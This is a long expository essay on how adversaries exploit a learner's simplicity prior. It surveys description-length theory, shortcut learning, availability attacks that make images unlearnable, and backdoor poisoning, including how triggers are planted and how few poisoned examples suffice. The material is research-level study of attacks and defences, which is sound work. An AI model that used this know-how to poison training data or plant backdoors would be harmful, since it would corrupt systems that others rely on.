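# Adversaries who exploit a learner's simplicity prior

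## What a simplicity prior is and how an adversary can use it

A simplicity prior is a rule that gives simpler hypotheses more initial probability than complex ones. It is a formal version of Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Statisticians and computer scientists build it into learning methods, and people apply something like it when they prefer a plain account of events to a convoluted one. The rule serves a learner well when the source of the data has no stake in what the learner concludes, but a fraudster or an attacker can arrange the data so that the simplest explanation of them is false.

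### Hypotheses, priors and evidence

A learner is anything that forms expectations from data, such as an investor, a scientist, a statistical program or a neural network. Suppose a learner sees the numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and has to predict the next one. If each number is double the one before, the next is 32. But the numbers could also be the most regions a circle can be divided into when straight lines join all the points on its edge, starting with one point and adding one each time. That rule gives 31 next. The rule "these five numbers and then zeros forever" fits just as well and gives 0.

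The five numbers are the learner's evidence, and the three rules are its hypotheses. The prior is the probability that the learner gives each hypothesis before seeing any evidence. To update by Bayes' rule, the learner multiplies each hypothesis's prior by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. All three rules predicted the five numbers with certainty, so updating leaves the ratios between their probabilities unchanged, and the choice between 32, 31 and 0 depends entirely on the prior.

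*On the Foundations of Universal Sequence Prediction* (Hutter, 2006) builds a prior for such cases from two principles. Epicurus advised keeping every explanation that is consistent with the facts, so every hypothesis gets a weight above zero. Occam's razor favours simple explanations, so a hypothesis that takes L bits to describe gets the weight 2^-L, and each extra bit halves it. If the doubling rule took 10 bits and the circle rule 25 (invented figures), the learner would favour 32 over 31 by 2^15 to 1, or 32,768 to 1. If 31 turned up, the doubling rule's weight would drop to zero, and the circle rule could take its place because it had kept a small weight.

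The weights halve with each extra bit of length because each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so the weights have to fall about that fast for their sum to stay finite. More precisely, by Kraft's inequality, the weights 2^-L add up to at most one in any code where no codeword is the beginning of another. Conversely, any probability distribution yields a code in which an outcome of probability Q takes about −log₂ Q bits, as *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) explains in its review of the theory. Choosing a prior is therefore equivalent to choosing a code.

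Hutter also proves a bound on this kind of learner's total error when a deterministic rule of L bits generates the sequence. If the error at each step is one minus the probability the learner gave to the correct next symbol, the errors over the whole infinite sequence add up to at most 0.69 × L, or about 17 for a 25-bit rule. The proof requires the rule to be among the learner's hypotheses, but it doesn't depend on who chose the rule or why, so the bound also covers sequences that an adversary picked. However, it doesn't limit how much harm any single error can do.

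### Code length and the crossover point

Real evidence is noisy, and a hypothesis that fits most of it may compete with a longer one that fits all of it. The usual way to compare them is to add up two costs. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, states the rule as follows: choose the hypothesis H that makes

L(H) + L(D|H)

as small as possible, where L(H) is the number of bits needed to describe the hypothesis and L(D|H) is the number needed to describe the data D once the hypothesis is known. The sum is the code length. For a hypothesis that assigns probabilities, the second part equals −log₂ P(D|H), so data that the hypothesis made likely are cheap to describe and surprises are expensive. The shortest code length belongs to the hypothesis with the largest value of 2^-L(H) × P(D|H), which is the simplicity prior times the fit to the evidence.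 Choosing by code length and choosing the most probable hypothesis by Bayes' rule come to the same thing.

Grünwald illustrates the second length with three strings of 10,000 binary digits. The first repeats 0001 throughout, so a one-line program can print it. The second comes from tossing a fair coin and almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. The third is irregular but has about four times as many 0s as 1s. A learner who knows that proportion can describe the string in roughly 7,200 bits, because each common 0 takes about a third of a bit and each rare 1 takes a little over two bits.

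An example with invented numbers shows how the trade-off between a rule's simplicity and its accuracy changes as data accumulate. Suppose a learner has to label images. A shortcut, meaning an easily learned feature that predicts the label in training but not in use, takes 50 bits to describe, and the true rule takes 500. The true rule is never wrong, but the shortcut fails on a few images, and correcting those errors adds an average of 0.1 bit per example. After 1,000 examples, the shortcut's code length is 50 + 100 = 150 bits, against 500 for the true rule. The true rule has the shorter code only after 450 / 0.1 = 4,500 examples, when the corrections have added 450 bits to the shortcut's code.

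An adversary who wants the learner to adopt the shortcut can move that point by removing images on which the shortcut fails.

| Waste per example | Images on which the shortcut fails | Examples needed before the true rule wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 bit | about 13 in 1,000 | 4,500 |
| 0.01 bit | about 0.9 in 1,000 | 45,000 |
| 0 | none | no number is enough |

Making the shortcut simpler, by contrast, achieves little. If the adversary found a version that took 20 bits instead of 50, the crossover would move only from 4,500 examples to 4,800. The adversary gains most from how well the shortcut fits the data. The learner also changes its mind abruptly. If the shortcut wastes 0.1 bit per example, every ten examples halve the odds in its favour. The odds start at 2^450 to 1 and are still 1,000 to 1 a hundred examples before the crossover, but a hundred examples after it they are 1,000 to 1 against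 the shortcut. A learner that monitors its own confidence therefore gets little warning.

The arithmetic follows a general rule that the amount of data needed grows with the difference in description length and shrinks as the waste per example rises. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) derives this rule and tests it on neural networks. The arithmetic also shows the limits of the common assurance that the prior stops mattering with enough data, which *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity* gives only "for typical data". Data from which someone has removed every exception are not typical, so in the last row of the table the prior decides the outcome however much data the learner collects.

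### Four meanings of "simple"

The lengths of 50 and 500 bits in the example were assumed. In practice, researchers measure simplicity in several ways, four of which recur in work on adversaries.

The most general measure of simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that produces the data or computes the rule, called Kolmogorov complexity. No program can find the shortest program in every case, so researchers use stand-ins. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023), for instance, relies mainly on a Lempel-Ziv measure, which comes from the same family of methods as everyday file compression. The length also depends on the programming language. Switching between two general-purpose languages changes any length by at most a fixed number of bits, which is negligible for very long data but can be decisive for short data. Muhlstein (2020) uses this dependence in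 *The Relativity of Induction* to object to Occam's razor itself. For any finite body of data and any finite set of hypotheses that fit it, one can choose a language that ranks those hypotheses by simplicity in any order. Grünwald replies to a similar charge that the theory does not permit just any code, and that its refined form assigns each family of hypotheses a complexity that does not depend on how anyone describes it. This reply works for many standard statistical models, but not for the unrestricted case Muhlstein has in mind, where "simplest" always means simplest for a particular learner.

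For classifiers, a more geometrical measure of simplicity uses the decision boundary, the surface that separates the inputs a classifier puts in one class from those it puts in another. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, call a feature simple if a boundary made of few straight pieces is enough to get the best accuracy that the feature allows. In their example of telling white swans from bears, a nearly straight boundary based on colour gets most pictures right but fails on polar bears, while a boundary based on shape has to bend much more but makes almost no mistakes.

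Another measure of simplicity is the size of the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that training sets. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) points out that the prior placed on the weights fixes how many bits it takes to describe them, which connects them to code length. Under a bell-shaped prior centred on zero, the bits needed for a weight grow with its square, so small weights take fewer bits. But weight size can mislead, because nearly the same function can have small weights or large ones. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) notes that in networks with batch normalisation, a step that rescales signals between layers, one can rescale the weights and leave the network's function nearly unchanged.

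Finally, "simple" can mean learned early, or from few examples. Marty and colleagues use it this way when they estimate description lengths in practice. This sense is closest to what people call the simplicity bias of neural networks, their tendency to settle on simple functions even though nobody specified a prior. The bias varies with the type of network. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) trained two types on the same artificial puzzles. Transformers, the design behind most language models, handled noisy features better but struggled to learn complex ones. Multilayer perceptrons, an older and plainer design, showed the opposite pattern.

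These measures can disagree, and parity is the standard example. A parity function takes a list of inputs, each +1 or −1, and multiplies together a chosen subset of them, so the answer depends on whether the subset contains an odd or even number of −1s. One sentence can describe it, and a small network with modest weights can compute it exactly, so it is simple both as a program and by its weights. Ordinary algebra can recover the hidden subset from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of inputs. Yet Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove that a standard form of gradient descent, the step-by-step method that trains neural networks, makes no useful progress on such a network unless the number of steps grows exponentially with the size of the subset. The result covers networks with one hidden layer, random starting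 weights and a slightly noisy version of the method. Parity is therefore close to unlearnable by training. Its obvious decision boundary is also complex, with as many parallel cuts as the subset has members.

Paren acknowledges that there is no consensus on a definition but expects the rival measures to agree closely in practice, "outside of carefully constructed functions". That is plausible for most natural data, but the exception matters here because adversaries construct functions carefully. A defender who screens data for patterns that are simple in one sense may miss a pattern that is simple in the sense that governs what the network learns.

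### What an adversary controls

The case for preferring simplicity depends on assumptions about where data come from. Under the no-free-lunch theorems, every learning method performs equally well when averaged over all possible data sets, so a preference for simplicity would have no advantage over a preference for complexity. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, object that this average treats random data sets as just as likely as structured ones. They call that assumption absurd for the real world, where structure is everywhere and exploiting it is useful.

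Grünwald's defence assumes less, because he treats the preference for simple models as a strategy for small samples, not as a belief that simple models are more likely to be true. Even if the truth is endlessly complicated, a simple model fitted to a small sample will usually make about as many errors on new data as it did on the sample, so the learner at least knows how far to rely on it. A complex model may fit the same sample perfectly and then fail badly on new data.

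Both defences suit data from nature, which are not chosen to mislead the learner. Such data can still mislead by accident. Most photographs of cows may happen to show grass, for example, but photographs from other places will tend to break the link. An adversary supplies the kind of structure that Rathmanner and Hutter tell the learner to exploit, in order to mislead it. Grünwald's defence requires the new data to come from the same source as the old, and an adversary can change the source once the learner has committed itself.

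Adversaries differ in how much they control, and five powers matter most.

- The content of the data. The adversary may invent or alter examples so that a false hypothesis, the planted hypothesis, fits them with little or no waste.
- The share of the data. Most attackers control only part of what the learner sees, but a small part may be enough. In the invented example, 13 images in every 1,000 contradict the shortcut. An adversary who adds 13 images that fit the shortcut and contradict the true rule makes the two rules equally inaccurate. The true rule then never catches up, although the adversary supplied barely 1.3 per cent of the data.
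- Which data the learner sees. An adversary who can only hide things may still cut the waste to zero by withholding every exception. Each remaining example is genuine, so checking them one by one reveals nothing.
- The moment at which the pattern breaks. Someone who reveals the number sequence term by term can wait until the learner has staked a fortune on 32 and then produce 31. Hutter's guarantee still holds, since this is only one error.
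- Knowledge of the learner. Which hypothesis is simplest depends on the learner's code or network, so it helps to know them. An adversary who knows the learner's method and chooses the data in response to it is an adaptive adversary, and poses the hardest test for any defence, because a change in the method leads to a change in the attack.

Whether a learner should suspect any of this depends partly on its background knowledge. Rathmanner and Hutter describe two gamblers, Fred and Scott, who lose money at roulette because the ball lands on zero abnormally often. Fred is in a large, well-known casino and blames bad luck. Scott knows some of the staff, has heard rumours of corruption at the roulette tables, and begins to suspect foul play. Both watched the same spins, but Scott had given a higher prior probability to the idea that somebody was arranging the results.

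### Three examples and four answers

The oldest of the common examples is the Ponzi scheme, a fraud in which the operator pays earlier investors with later investors' money and calls the payments profit. The record of payments fits the hypothesis of a sound business until the new money runs out, when the sums at risk may be at their largest.

Machine learning researchers call such interference data poisoning, which means altering or adding training data to change what a model learns. In one kind, the attacker adds the same faint pattern to every training image of a class, and the model learns to use the pattern as a shortcut instead of learning to recognize the objects. It then fails on ordinary images, which lack the pattern. Some people do this to their own pictures to make them useless for training. Researchers call this an availability attack and the altered pictures unlearnable examples.

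A backdoor is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The model gives the attacker's preferred answer when the trigger is present and handles ordinary inputs correctly, so routine tests don't detect the backdoor. Shah and colleagues trace backdoors to networks' tendency to learn superficial patterns, which also produces shortcuts. However, a rule with a secret exception looks longer than the same rule without one.

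There are four main proposals for how a learner should respond to such adversaries. It can weaken its preference for simplicity, so that a more complex truth needs less evidence to become more probable than the planted hypothesis. It can strengthen the preference, on the view that deception adds complications that a stricter learner would not learn. It can use more evidence, including evidence about who supplied the data and what they stand to gain, until the planted hypothesis is no longer the simplest account of everything the learner knows. Or it can keep its beliefs and act more cautiously, relying less on any prediction that would be ruinous if wrong.

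## The case for weakening the preference for simplicity

If a learner always relies on the easiest feature that predicts the answer, an adversary who supplies that feature controls what it learns. The adversary doesn't have to hide the true pattern, because the learner settles on the planted one first. Paren, borrowing definitions from Hermann and colleagues, distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how closely it correlates with the label, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract and use it. Advocates of weakening the preference for simplicity argue that neural networks give availability far too much weight.

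In the invented example of a 50-bit shortcut and a 500-bit true rule, reducing the penalty for each bit of a rule's description from one bit to half a bit would let the learner reach the true rule after 2,250 examples instead of 4,500. But weakening the preference doesn't help if the shortcut fits every training example, because even a slight preference for simplicity then favors the shortcut. The main proposals therefore also make the learner develop complex hypotheses alongside the simple one.

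### Networks that use only the easiest feature

Shah and colleagues made the case in 2020 with artificial data in which they controlled how simple each feature was. Each feature is a single number. In a linear feature, the positive examples lie above zero and the negative ones below, so one cut separates them. In a slab feature, the two classes alternate in bands, called slabs. With three slabs, the negative examples lie in the middle and the positive ones on both sides, so a classifier needs two cuts. With seven slabs, it needs six. Either kind of feature alone can predict the label perfectly. A typical dataset had 50 features, one linear and 49 with five slabs each.

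To find out which features a trained network used, the researchers randomised one feature at a time. In each test example, they replaced that feature's value with one drawn at random from the data, which broke its connection with the label, and left the other features unchanged. If the network then does no better than guessing, it depended on that feature, and if its answers stay the same, it ignored it.

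The networks relied only on the linear feature. Randomising it reduced them to guessing, while randomising all the slab features at once had no effect, even on their confidence in their answers. This held even with 249 slab features and only one linear feature. Yet when the researchers removed the linear feature, the networks learned the slabs perfectly from the same number of examples. Changing the type of network, the training algorithm or the scale of the starting weights made no difference.

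Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer. In the data for the proof, the slab feature is 0 for every negative example and either +1 or −1, with equal chances, for every positive one, so its average is zero in both classes. Early in training, the +1 and −1 examples push the network's weights in opposite directions and their effects largely cancel out, while the linear feature always pushes in the same direction. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) explains the theorem as steady growth for the linear feature and fluctuation for the slab feature. By the end of training, the weights on the linear feature exceed those on the slab feature by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of features. The theorem holds even if the slab feature separates the classes by a much wider gap than the linear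 feature does.

The researchers then joined handwritten digits from the MNIST collection to colour photographs from CIFAR-10, so that every 0 came with a car and every 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks learned to use only the digit. Swapping the photographs at random had no effect on their answers, although one of the four, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 per cent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

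The digit was a perfect guide in that experiment, so the networks could classify the images without using another feature. Shah and colleagues also tested networks on data where the simple feature was less accurate than the complex ones. They added noise to the linear feature so that a learner relying on it could be right at most 95 per cent of the time, and combined it with 49 seven-slab features that were each right 100 per cent of the time. They tried 180 combinations of training settings for each network and kept the best. The networks still used only the noisy feature and scored about 95 per cent on new data. They scored at least 98 per cent on the training data, so they had memorised many of the exceptions instead of learning a rule that explained them.

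A simplicity prior based on description length would not have favoured this outcome. The noisy feature gives no information about one example in ten, and each of those labels takes one bit to record, which comes to about 4,000 bits over the 40,000 training examples. A rule with six cuts is probably only tens of bits longer than a rule with one. In this case the networks' simplicity bias was much stronger than such a prior would justify, and weakening it would have improved their accuracy even without an adversary. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts* reports a similar result in real images, where networks classifying textures often relied on a few coarse patterns even though the fine detail was more predictive.

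Two common remedies failed. The first was an ensemble, in which several networks are trained separately and their answers combined. This helps if the available features are equally simple, because each network learns a different one. On data made only of five-slab features, single networks scored about 75 per cent, and ensembles of ten did about 20 points better. But when the data also included a noisy linear feature, every network relied on it and made the same mistakes, so combining them gained nothing. The second remedy was adversarial training, in which a network is trained on inputs altered to fool it. On the joined pictures, this raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to 98 per cent or more, but the networks still made no use of the photographs.

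Introducing the linear feature only after the network had learned the slab features did help. When Shah and colleagues tried this, the network kept using the slabs to some extent. But to do this in practice, a defender would need a dataset without the suspect feature, and so would need to know which feature to suspect.

The bias also makes a network easy to manipulate after training. The researchers looked for a single small change that would make a network misclassify all the joined pictures, and 99.3 per cent of the change they found fell on the digit. Such a network also stays just as confident when every feature except the simplest supports the opposite answer, so its confidence gives no warning of the conflict.

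### How availability attacks exploit the bias

Shah and colleagues built their datasets to expose the bias, and they conjectured that it matters more widely. Availability attacks provide evidence from ordinary photographs, with a planted feature too faint for people to see.

The early attacks followed different ideas. Some looked for alterations to the training images that would leave the trained network as bad as possible at recognising clean images. Another made the training images so easy to classify that the network's errors fell almost to zero, which left it nothing to learn from. Others reused the kind of alteration that fools a network after training. In *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) investigated why they all worked. They took the added patterns from four attacks, one of them in two versions, and gave each pattern the label of its picture.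 They then fitted a linear model, which can only draw flat boundaries, to the patterns alone. It classified between 91.5 and 100 per cent of them correctly, but a linear model fitted to the clean CIFAR-10 images classified only 49.9 per cent correctly. All four attacks had added patterns much simpler than the pictures themselves.

This did not yet show that simplicity caused the damage, because the patterns might have shared some other property. Yu and colleagues therefore generated artificial noise without using the pictures or any neural network. They designed it mainly so that flat boundaries could separate the noise for one class from the noise for another. A ResNet-18, a standard image network, normally reached 94.69 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10. After training on pictures with this noise, it scored 13.54 per cent on clean ones, where guessing would give 10. The noise took seconds to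 produce, while the earlier attacks often needed hours or days. In a test on photographs of 10,575 people, the researchers altered only the pictures of 50. The network then recognised those 50 people 13.6 per cent of the time and the others more than 80 per cent.

If an attacker alters every image of a class, using the shortcut wastes no code length, so more images of the same kind don't help the network.

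*Perturbation-Induced Linearization* (Liu, Chen and Zhang, 2026) makes the role of simplicity even clearer, because it produces unlearnable examples using only linear classifiers. For CIFAR-10 this took about 40 seconds, compared with 15 hours for one of the methods that rely on deep networks, and it cut the accuracy of a ResNet-18 from 92.11 to 12.77 per cent. On a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, accuracy fell from 66 to about 2 per cent. When the researchers added patterns from randomly chosen classes to clean test images, the network gave the label that went with the pattern in 96.36 per cent of cases, whatever the picture showed.

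Liu and colleagues suggest that unlearnable examples make deep networks behave more like linear ones. They measured this by how much accuracy a network loses under a simple attack that works best on nearly linear models, and all eight methods they compared made the drop in accuracy larger. The measure is indirect, since a network can be vulnerable to that attack for other reasons.

There is also evidence that linear shortcuts don't fully explain these attacks. Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* that linear classifiers trained on poisoned CIFAR-10 images get more than 30 per cent of clean images right, while deep networks can fall to 10 per cent. If the attacks worked only by offering a linear shortcut, one would expect linear classifiers to lose at least as much accuracy. Some attacks, such as autoregressive poisoning, don't offer a linear shortcut.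 Each pixel of the pattern it adds follows from its neighbours by a fixed formula, and flat boundaries separate these patterns even less well than they separate clean images. The attack nevertheless reduced a ResNet-18 to 17.41 per cent accuracy. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Current Status of Neural Tangent Generalization Attacks* (2026), which tested the altered pictures instead of the isolated patterns, also treats this attack as a counterexample. It found a strong linear relationship with the labels for four other attacks and a moderate one for two more.

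Zhu and colleagues propose a different account, based on the features a network extracts. The more damaging the attack, the less information the features extracted from poisoned images carry about those extracted from the clean originals. This explanation is looser because it describes what a successful attack does to a network but not which patterns will succeed. Simplicity may also still matter in autoregressive poisoning. A fixed formula linking neighbouring pixels is a short program, and image networks are built to pick up relationships between neighbouring pixels. The pattern may therefore be simple for the network to learn, even though it is complex for a flat boundary.

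One of their findings complicates the case for weakening the preference. Shallow networks, which can express only relatively simple functions, lost less accuracy to the attacks than deep ones. They were much less accurate to begin with, so this is not a good reason to use them, but it shows that a learner capable of more complex functions is not necessarily safer.

*SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) surveys 187 works on preventing models from learning data or making them forget it. It defines shortcuts as patterns that an attacker can design without training a network, and distinguishes them from alterations that raise or lower a model's training error and from alterations that change how a network represents an image internally. Researchers have extended such methods from pictures to text, speech, music and video. The survey's experiments show that fairly small changes to a trained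 network's weights can often recover much of the knowledge the attack was meant to keep from it. This suggests that the shortcut diverts the network from the useful features without putting them out of reach, which is encouraging for efforts to make the network use them.

### When the adversary supplies only part of the data

The most dramatic results come from experiments in which the attacker altered every image, or every image in a class. Yu and colleagues also poisoned only part of CIFAR-10 and compared a network trained on all the images with one trained on only the clean images.

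| Share of images poisoned | Accuracy with clean images only | Accuracy with clean and poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 93.9% | 94.0% |
| 50% | 92.4% | 92.9% |
| 80% | 86.5% | 86.3% |
| 90% | 82.6% | 85.7% |

With 80 per cent of the images poisoned, the network did about as well as if it had trained on only the clean ones. The poisoned images taught it almost nothing, but they did not stop it from learning from the rest. Liu and colleagues found the same with their own method. Adding 45,000 poisoned images to a clean set improved accuracy no more than adding 5,000 clean ones would have.

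They explain this by the direction in which each group of images pushes the network's weights during training. They found that the average push from the poisoned images was nearly perpendicular to the average push from the clean ones. To a first approximation, a step in one direction therefore leaves the error on the other group almost unchanged. If a share *a* of the data is poisoned, the network learns from the clean images at 1 − *a* times the normal speed. Accuracy drops sharply only once more than about 80 per cent of the images are poisoned, because too few clean images are left. A network trained on the clean images alone shows the same drop.

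An availability attack lets data owners make their own pictures useless for training, but it doesn't control what a network learns from other people's pictures. Whoever supplies the easiest feature therefore has only limited control over the learner. This also suggests that a network with a strong simplicity bias can learn a complex rule if enough of its data lack the shortcut.

The finding seems to conflict with the experiment in which networks kept relying on a feature that was only 95 per cent predictive. The difference may lie in the examples that the simple feature left unexplained. Once a shortcut accounts for most of the examples, the network learns mainly from the rest. With 80 per cent of CIFAR-10 poisoned, 10,000 ordinary photographs remained, enough for the network to reach 86.5 per cent accuracy. The experiment by Shah and colleagues left about 4,000 ambiguous examples, perhaps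 too few for a network to find a seven-slab rule before it memorised them. If this is right, a shortcut does harm by reducing the number of examples the network can learn from, and a defender could gain as much from collecting more exceptions to the shortcut as from changing the network.

### Training models to rely on different features

Ordinary ensembles fail because every member chooses the same simple feature. Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021), in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, proposed to train a group of models together and penalise them for being alike. To compare two models, they use each model's input gradient, a list of numbers showing how much its main output would change if each part of the input changed slightly. A model that looks only at the digit has large values for the features that come from the digit and values near zero elsewhere. If two models rely on the same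 features in the same way, their gradients point in the same direction, and multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results gives a large number. Training then minimises

(sum of the models' errors) + λ × (sum of the overlaps between their gradients),

where λ sets how strongly the method enforces diversity. The first term keeps every model accurate on the training data. The second pushes the models to disagree about what would happen if the input changed, and so to give different answers on examples unlike those in training.

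This formula has no term for complexity. The method produces more complex models because ordinary training already yields a model at the simple end of the range, so a model that has to differ from it can only be more complex. Each model's training is still biased toward simplicity, but the group no longer consists of copies of the simplest solution.

To test the method, the researchers made pictures from four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a CIFAR-10 photograph. Each block alone was enough to predict which of two classes the picture belonged to. They then tested the models on pictures in which only one block was still informative, so a model relying on any other block would score about 50 per cent. The table shows the score of the best model in each group.

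| Models | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ordinary models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 32 models trained to differ | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
| 96 models trained to differ | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| Model trained with only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

None of the ordinary models learned anything from the last three blocks. Each block was used by at least one of the models trained to differ, though none quite matched a model that had only that block to learn from. Most of these models specialised in a single block, more often an easy one than a hard one.

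On more realistic pictures, the gains were much smaller. One dataset tests whether a model can recognise activities such as climbing when the training pictures show climbers on rock and the test pictures show them on ice. In groups of 64 models, the best model's score rose from 64.9 to 67.1 per cent. Another dataset tests whether a model trained on some styles of picture, such as photographs and cartoons, can recognise objects in a new style. The best model's average score there rose from 82.9 to 84.2 per cent. In both cases, the researchers picked the best model by its test results, which a learner in the real world would not have.

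In *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, Yunis (2026) revisited the problem using methods based on the structure of a network's weights. He got networks to take more information from the CIFAR half of the joined pictures, without special assumptions about the task or the type of network. But in language models, none of the several ways he tried to encourage diversity did better on unfamiliar text than varying only the models' random starting points. So far, most of the evidence that diversity training overcomes the simplicity bias comes from data built to contain separate, clearly predictive features.

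### How much simplicity a learner needs

The no-free-lunch theorems imply that a learner with no preference among rules could not generalise. For every rule that fits the training pictures and labels a new picture a cat, another rule agrees with it on every other picture but labels this one a dog, so a learner that weighs all such rules equally can only guess. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reviews a large body of research that attributes neural networks' ability to generalise to their simplicity bias.

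The practical question is how strong the preference should be, and for which tasks. Teney, Jiang and colleagues studied this in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?* (2025) by changing a network's activation function, the formula each unit applies to its input before passing the result on. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Earlier work had identified it as a main source of the simplicity bias. The researchers searched by computer for the activation function that gave the best results on new data for each task. If networks benefit from their bias towards simple functions, the search should end up close to ReLU.

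For image classification, a search for better activation functions that started from ReLU found a slightly smoother version that many networks already use, and accuracy hardly improved. But when networks had to predict a number instead of choosing a class, or learn from tables of data, activation functions that allowed more complex solutions often did clearly better. On 16 tabular datasets, they closed the gap between ordinary networks and decision trees, an older method that handles abrupt changes well. Networks with these functions also learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock, about ten times faster.

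These results support weakening the bias for some tasks, but not for image classification, the subject of most research on availability attacks. The bias that attackers exploit there is close to the best one for clean data, so weakening it may lower accuracy when nobody is attacking. It may also make the network more vulnerable to backdoors if, as some researchers argue, backdoors need spare capacity.

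Teney and colleagues also tried their method on images that joined a digit to a photograph. A ReLU network used only the digit, but a different activation function could steer the network towards the photograph. This shows that the preference for digits comes partly from the network's design. With enough further training, however, the network again came to rely mainly on the simple features, so the researchers had to stop early to keep the benefit. They had also found the activation function using a separate set of pictures in which only the photograph predicted the label, so the information that the photograph was the right feature came from them rather than from the training data.

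The same difficulty arises with a group of diverse models. They all fit the training data, so we can't tell from those data which one to trust. Holding back some of the data for testing doesn't help, because a model that relies on the shortcut will pass that test too. Teney and colleagues illustrate this in their earlier paper with the pictures of climbers. If every climber in training is on rock, the same pictures and labels could just as well be meant for teaching a model to recognise places, so someone has to specify that the task is to recognise activities.

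A learner could use a general rule instead. Choosing the simplest model in the group would bring back the original problem. Choosing the most complex would be no safer, because a complex feature isn't necessarily the intended one, and an adversary who knew the rule could plant one. Averaging all the models helped a little on the pictures of activities, where the more complex models happened to be better, but the researchers warn that this is not a general benefit. They also discuss a suggestion from language research that any simple correlation in a dataset is probably spurious. They think it may be useful as tasks become more complex, because more misleading patterns will be simpler than the task, but they argue that it can't hold for every task.

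Teney and colleagues therefore choose between the models in a separate step that uses outside information. This could be a small set of examples collected under different conditions, pairs of examples that differ only in the feature that matters, or an expert's inspection of which features each model relies on. A few examples may be enough to choose between trained models, even if they are far too few to train one. But this step works against an adversary only if the adversary doesn't control the source of the extra information. If the climbers in the extra pictures are all on rock too, the model that recognises rock will pass again.

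## The case for strengthening the preference for simplicity

Advocates of a stronger preference for simplicity argue that it makes backdoors harder to plant. A backdoored model has to learn both the true rule and an exception for the trigger, which together take longer to describe than the true rule alone. A weaker preference may help a learner resist planted shortcuts, but it also makes such exceptions easier to learn.

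Suppose, using invented figures, that the exception takes 30 bits to describe and the training set has 10,000 images, a few of them poisoned. A learner that sticks to the true rule has to record which images contradict it. Identifying one image takes about 13 bits and listing three takes about 37, so three poisoned images are enough to make the exception worth learning. If the learner triples the penalty for each bit of a hypothesis's description, the penalty for the exception rises to 90 bits and the attacker needs eight poisoned images, which are still easy to supply. The strongest version of the argument therefore calls for a learner that can't represent the exception at all.

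### Room for a hidden rule

*Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) works out when a learner's set of possible rules, its hypothesis class, is too limited to allow a backdoor. In the paper's model, the learner sorts inputs into two classes, and its hypothesis class includes the true rule. The attacker picks a trigger that doesn't change an input's true label, such as an invisible pixel added to a spam email. The attacker then adds the trigger to examples of one class, labels them as the other, and puts them in the training set. The learner chooses a rule that makes as few mistakes as possible on the whole training set. For the attack to succeed, some rule in the class must fit the clean and poisoned examples perfectly, and the rule the learner chooses must give the attacker's label to nearly all new inputs with the trigger.

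Their central concept, memorization capacity, measures how much a learner could store without changing its ordinary behaviour. There are 2^k ways to give each of k separate, non-empty sets of inputs one of the two labels. The learner can memorise these sets if, for every such labelling, its class contains a rule that produces those labels and still agrees with the true rule on ordinary data with probability one. The capacity is the largest k for which such sets exist.

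The inputs that carry a given trigger form one such set. If the learner can memorise that set, the attacker only has to supply enough examples to make the learner do so. Manoj and Blum measure capacity by counting only the sets that the available triggers can produce. They prove that a successful attack exists if this capacity is at least one, and that none exists if it is zero. A capacity of k lets the attacker plant k backdoors at once.

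Even a very simple learner can learn a backdoor. Suppose each input is a pair of numbers, x and z, and the true label is positive when x is above zero. The learner predicts the sign of ax + bz, so its decision boundary is a straight line through the origin. In ordinary data, x lies between −1 and 1 and z is always 0, so b has no effect. An attacker can take some positive examples, set z to 10 as a trigger, and label them negative. The rule with a = 1 and b = −1 then fits all the data. It classifies every ordinary input correctly, but an input with the trigger scores at most 1 − 10 = −9 and is classified as negative.

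Now suppose that ordinary inputs fill a disc around the origin, so z varies as freely as x. Any weight on z tilts the line and mislabels a wedge of ordinary inputs. Only the true line labels the whole disc correctly, so the capacity is zero and the backdoor doesn't fit.

In both cases the learner draws straight lines, which are among the simplest rules. The backdoor was possible only when ordinary data left one of the learner's settings undetermined. Manoj and Blum show that if the data occupy only s of the d dimensions available to a linear classifier, its capacity is at least d − s. A simple class of rules is therefore not enough to make a learner safe. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) proves that a single poisoned example can backdoor a linear model. The case for a stronger preference for simplicity holds only if the learner is no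 more complex than its task.

This can be measured in another of their examples, where the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1 and a rule may switch its label a limited number of times as the input increases. Each hidden exception needs two extra switches, one to enter it and one to leave. If the true rule switches s times and the learner allows d switches, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. For a task that needs one switch, a learner that allows nine has room for at least four exceptions, while a learner that allows three is guaranteed room for only one. To set the limit correctly, however, the defender would have to know how many switches the true rule needs.

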